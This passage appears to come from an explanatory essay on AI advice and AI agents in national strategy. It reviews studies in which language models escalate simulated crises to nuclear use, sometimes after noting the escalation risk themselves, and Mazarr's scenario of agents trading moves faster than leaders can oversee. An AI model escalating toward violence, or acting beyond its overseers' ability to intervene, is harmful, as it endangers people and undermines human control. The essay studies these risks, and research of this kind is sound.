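Neither set of experiments shows how a defense secretary would behave. The participants had no reason to prefer one answer to another, but Bush's officials badly wanted a particular answer. If Mazarr is right about motivated reasoning, leaders may surrender to an AI that agrees with them and show aversion to one that does not. An experiment to test this would have to use questions on which the participants already held strong views.

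### Using AI to expose choices

Chivvis and Kavanagh take the possible benefits seriously. They asked technology and regional experts to work through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options. The experts wanted to know how the system reached its options and to compare them with the views of the people in the room. Doing so would slow a decision down.

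Chivvis and Kavanagh think such an assistant could question assumptions, argue against the favored plan, and check that a group has considered every major alternative. This could have been valuable in 2002, when nobody had to defend the invasion of Iraq against an alternative. But Chivvis and Kavanagh also fear that people would hesitate to challenge a system they thought was all-knowing. One expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table. The assistant was imaginary, so the exercise is only evidence of what experts expect AI advice to do.

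A planning team at U.S. Forces Japan has tried something similar with real models. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, describes how he and his colleagues used AI, including Claude, to generate several competing accounts of their command's purpose. The command handles military readiness, relations with Japan, and policy and diplomacy, often all at once. Each account was coherent but failed at some point, usually because it put one role above another. The planners concluded that the roles could not fit into a single hierarchy and advised the commander to accept three separate roles, each with its own mission.

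The method depends on producing drafts quickly, which Denzel also sees as the main danger. Slow drafting used to force planners to dwell on difficult issues. Now a staff can quickly produce a balanced plan that lists every objective without ranking them, and he has seen staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as a substitute for a decision. He wants planners to show commanders where each version fails, so that commanders have to choose what to sacrifice.

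Before the Iraq war, this might have meant putting a plan for a quick exit beside a plan for a long occupation. Bush and Rumsfeld could have discovered in 2002 that they wanted different things. But Denzel's evidence is one planner's account of his own team, and his colleagues were looking for flaws. A staff eager to please a determined leader could use the same models to write five versions of the plan he already favored.

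### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgment

Denzel holds that no algorithm can decide what a commander should prioritize. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, reach a similar view from economics. They distinguish prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which determines what the possible outcomes are worth. They argue that because someone still has to decide what each prediction means for the choice at hand, cheaper prediction makes human judgment more valuable, just as cheaper bread makes people want more butter.

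Suppose a leader is considering a military strike. Let p be its chance of success, B the benefit of success and C the harm of failure, both measured against doing nothing. The strike is worthwhile if pB > (1 − p)C, that is, if p > C/(B + C). Suppose an AI system correctly estimates p at 70 percent. A leader who thinks failure would be as bad as success would be good should strike, because p only has to exceed 50 percent. A leader who thinks failure would be three times as bad should not, because p would have to exceed 75 percent. A better forecast would settle their disagreement only if it put p below 50 percent or above 75 percent.

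Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data exists and how difficult the judgment is. Logistics has plentiful data and clear goals, so it suits automation. Intelligence and planning suit a combination of people and machines. Strategy and command combine sparse data with hard judgments, so people keep the advantage over machines. This classification resembles Mazarr's distinction between risk and uncertainty.

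But Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 about AI as a prediction technology. Current models also recommend what to do, and any recommendation to strike implies some view of B and C, even if nobody has stated one. A leader who accepts the recommendation may unknowingly accept a judgment along with a forecast.

Their argument also concerns the value of judgment rather than how much of it leaders will exercise. Shaw and Nave's participants often accepted the chatbot's answer instead of working out their own, even when they had all the information they needed to solve the puzzle. As a sensible precaution before seeing any AI recommendation, leaders could write down what they would count as success and what they would risk for it, which Bush and his advisers never had to do for Iraq.

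## What does Mazarr expect if AI systems make strategy themselves?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little human direction. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr considers what he calls a radical future, in which governments use agents to seek advantage over rivals who are mostly using agents too. The chapter appears in Hal Brands's collection *Geopolitics of AI*, and its subtitle refers to four hypotheses on "agentic strategy". RAND's page on the chapter gives the argument and main findings but doesn't list the hypotheses.

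Mazarr begins with Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Some posters were people posing as agents, but many exchanges were authentic, and a few were ominous. He asks readers to imagine similar agents working for governments. Each would have to judge other countries' intentions, which in many cases other agents would have formed.

### Strategy at machine speed

Mazarr expects the two sides' AI agents to make dozens of moves a day. One side's agent makes a small move to probe for an advantage, and the other's detects it and replies, which gives the first agent a new situation to respond to. Leaders could switch their own agent off, but the rival's would carry on, so they would be afraid to step in and might end up only watching.

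For comparison, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study of AI models in simulated nuclear crises, puts the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis at 43 hours. Two agents trading 48 moves a day would make 86 moves in that time.

Mazarr doubts that leaders would ever hand over strategy completely, but they could lose control without deciding to. He expects organizations to steadily integrate AI into more of what they do, perhaps to an extreme degree. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those statements don't cover the many lesser moves that could bring a crisis to that point.

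A simple calculation shows why leaders might never find the right moment to stop the agent. Suppose each exchange has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war, and there are 48 exchanges a day. A leader deciding whether to sit out the next exchange weighs a 0.1 percent risk against a likely loss of ground, and will probably let the agent continue. Over 30 days, the chance of war is 1 − 0.999^1,440, or about 76 percent. The result depends on these invented numbers. If most moves were as harmless as rewording a diplomatic note, even thousands of them would add little risk. The argument also assumes that pausing would put the leader at a serious disadvantage. A few hours matter greatly during a missile attack but hardly at all in a tariff dispute.

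The leaders in this scenario resemble the bankers in Mazarr's earlier book, who felt they had to keep up with their industry. The comparison is an inference from that book. If it holds, better warnings from the agent would not help much, because leaders who think they can't pause are unlikely to act on them.

### Mazarr's exercises with three models

Mazarr tested strategy scenarios on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, having the models react to one another's moves and then discuss the lessons. He reports that even models aware of the risk of escalation can get drawn into contests of move and countermove that spiral toward conflict. He calls this evidence "anecdotal" because he used relatively few queries and scenarios with a few specific models.

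A few exchanges can show that a model may warn of escalation and then escalate anyway, which would mean that awareness of the danger is not enough to prevent it. But they give only a very rough estimate of how often this happens. If three out of four exchanges had escalated, for example, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 19 to 99 percent.

The games also cannot isolate the cause of a spiral, because whoever writes a scenario decides what is at stake, which moves are available and when the game stops, and any of these could produce one. The models' discussion of the lessons is probably the weakest evidence, since a model can write sensible commentary that has little to do with what determined its moves.

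### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Payne ran a much larger exercise of the same kind. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, 329 turns in all, as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Their developers have since replaced all three models.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received each option's description but not its numerical rank.

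In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear weapons used on the battlefield. The exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signaling.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
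| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne appears to count every action ranked at or above tactical use. Threats of a strategic strike rank higher than tactical use on the ladder, so some games in the first column may have involved only a threat.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest option any model chose, a return to the starting line, accounted for 6.9 percent of actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear moves.

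Payne also found the gap between awareness and restraint that Mazarr describes. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" but escalated to a strategic nuclear threat in the same turn.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between settings. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every match against the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, the median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000, and it won 75 percent of its games. A test without deadlines would have made it look safe. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

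### How the rules favored escalation

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had escalated more generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A player that consistently chose milder actions than its opponent would therefore lose ground, even if restraint would be wise in a real crisis. The scoring rule already builds in something close to Kahn's view that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage, though Payne takes GPT-5.2's early defeats as support for that view.

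Accidents could also escalate the conflict. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving up one to three rungs on the escalation ladder, and no accident ever moved an action down. The opponent saw only the higher action and could not know it was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened because an accident escalated a lesser action it had chosen, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

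The prompts also influenced the models' choices. Payne described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, and Gemini then used those traits to explain its erratic play. One scenario included a line telling a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited it as a reason to press its advantage.

Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under identical rules, and that each kept its style whichever country it played. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but much weaker evidence of how often any of them would use nuclear weapons in a game that rewarded a settlement.

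People haven't played Payne's game, so it lacks a human baseline, but other studies offer partial ones. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues report that most models de-escalated little even in neutral scenarios, whereas people in similar war games tend to be more cautious. They suggest that the models learned this from scholarship that mostly studies how nations escalate, but they have not tested the idea. Payne cites Lamparth and colleagues, who found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis.

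ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest*, however, reports that Claude often chose peace over victory when Good Start Labs had models play the board game Diplomacy against each other. The versions of Claude may have differed, but the contrast with its hawkish play for Payne at least suggests that a model's conduct in one game is a poor guide to its conduct in another.

### Jensen's tests of single decisions

Jensen and his colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI removed the opponent and the scoring. For their nuclear benchmark, two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They collected about 380,000 responses by running each prompt five times on each of eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview,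 GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Nearly all of those answers recommended a threat. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did.

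This result differs sharply from Payne's, even though both studies tested GPT-5.2. Part of the difference is that Jensen and colleagues report a rate per answer, while Payne reports a rate per game, and his games averaged nearly 16 turns. A model with a steady 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. That is still far below the 64 to 86 percent in Payne's games, so most of the gap must come from something else, such as the scoring, the pressure of a losing position or an opponent that keeps escalating.

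The same arithmetic applies to the future Mazarr describes, because an agent with enough chances to make a rare choice will probably make it at least once. Inconsistency makes this worse. Models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation prompt only 43 percent of the time, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of those prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that tested its agent once on such a prompt could easily get the non-nuclear answer, then get the nuclear one in a crisis.

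However, consistency does not guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

Small changes to the question changed some of the models' answers. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's nuclear rate by 8.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4.2, but had no significant effect on most of the other models. The order of the options also affected some answers. On arms-control questions, Llama picked whichever option came second about 65 percent of the time.

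The list of options also affects the result, most clearly in an earlier benchmark from the same group. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used 400 scenarios and 66,473 questions to test seven models that are now old: two sizes of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2 72B. When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. When the researchers added a threat of force as a third option, Gemini mostly chose that.

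Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues added DeepSeek V3 in the version they published in 2026, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*. They found that DeepSeek V3, Qwen2, Gemini and the smaller Llama were significantly more escalatory than Claude and GPT-4o.

The two benchmarks gave different results on which countries get aggressive advice. In one, the older models tended to recommend more escalation to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. In the nuclear benchmark, the average rate of nuclear recommendations was lowest for the United States, at about 10 percent, and highest for North Korea, at 31 percent. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and questions differed. The gaps between countries don't necessarily show bias either, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a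 conventional attack.

Neither benchmark tests Mazarr's spiral, because nobody responds to the model's move. They also leave out much of what diplomats do, such as sending private signals or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options in a small sample of the nuclear prompts, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

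### Is speed or overconfidence the greater danger?

Jacquelyn Schneider, one of Rivera's co-authors, also has a chapter in Brands's book. Alnajar quotes its conclusion that overconfidence is more likely than fear to lead to preemption. That conclusion complicates Mazarr's picture of frightened leaders.

Leaders who fear falling behind will let their agents keep acting, but fear of war gives leaders a reason to stop them. Payne suggests that fear of war restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack it. If Schneider is right, an agent's lack of fear would remove a restraint on war more than a cause of it. Still, two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without using nuclear weapons, so a model can show restraint for other reasons, perhaps because of its training.

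Payne's games also show that escalation doesn't require speed. The sides moved in turns, and a deadline limited the number of turns rather than the time a model had to think. Yet Claude, playing against itself, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. In another game, Claude showed something like overconfidence. It was well ahead with one turn left and, when GPT-5.2 failed to follow through on a nuclear threat, Claude concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won.

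Bush ordered updated war plans about sixteen months before the invasion of Iraq, so a lack of time does not explain the missing debate. Overconfidence looks like the greater danger at the start of a conflict, and making agents wait between moves would do little to help leaders who are already certain. Speed would matter more when leaders have doubts, because agents trading moves every half hour could leave them no time to act on those doubts.
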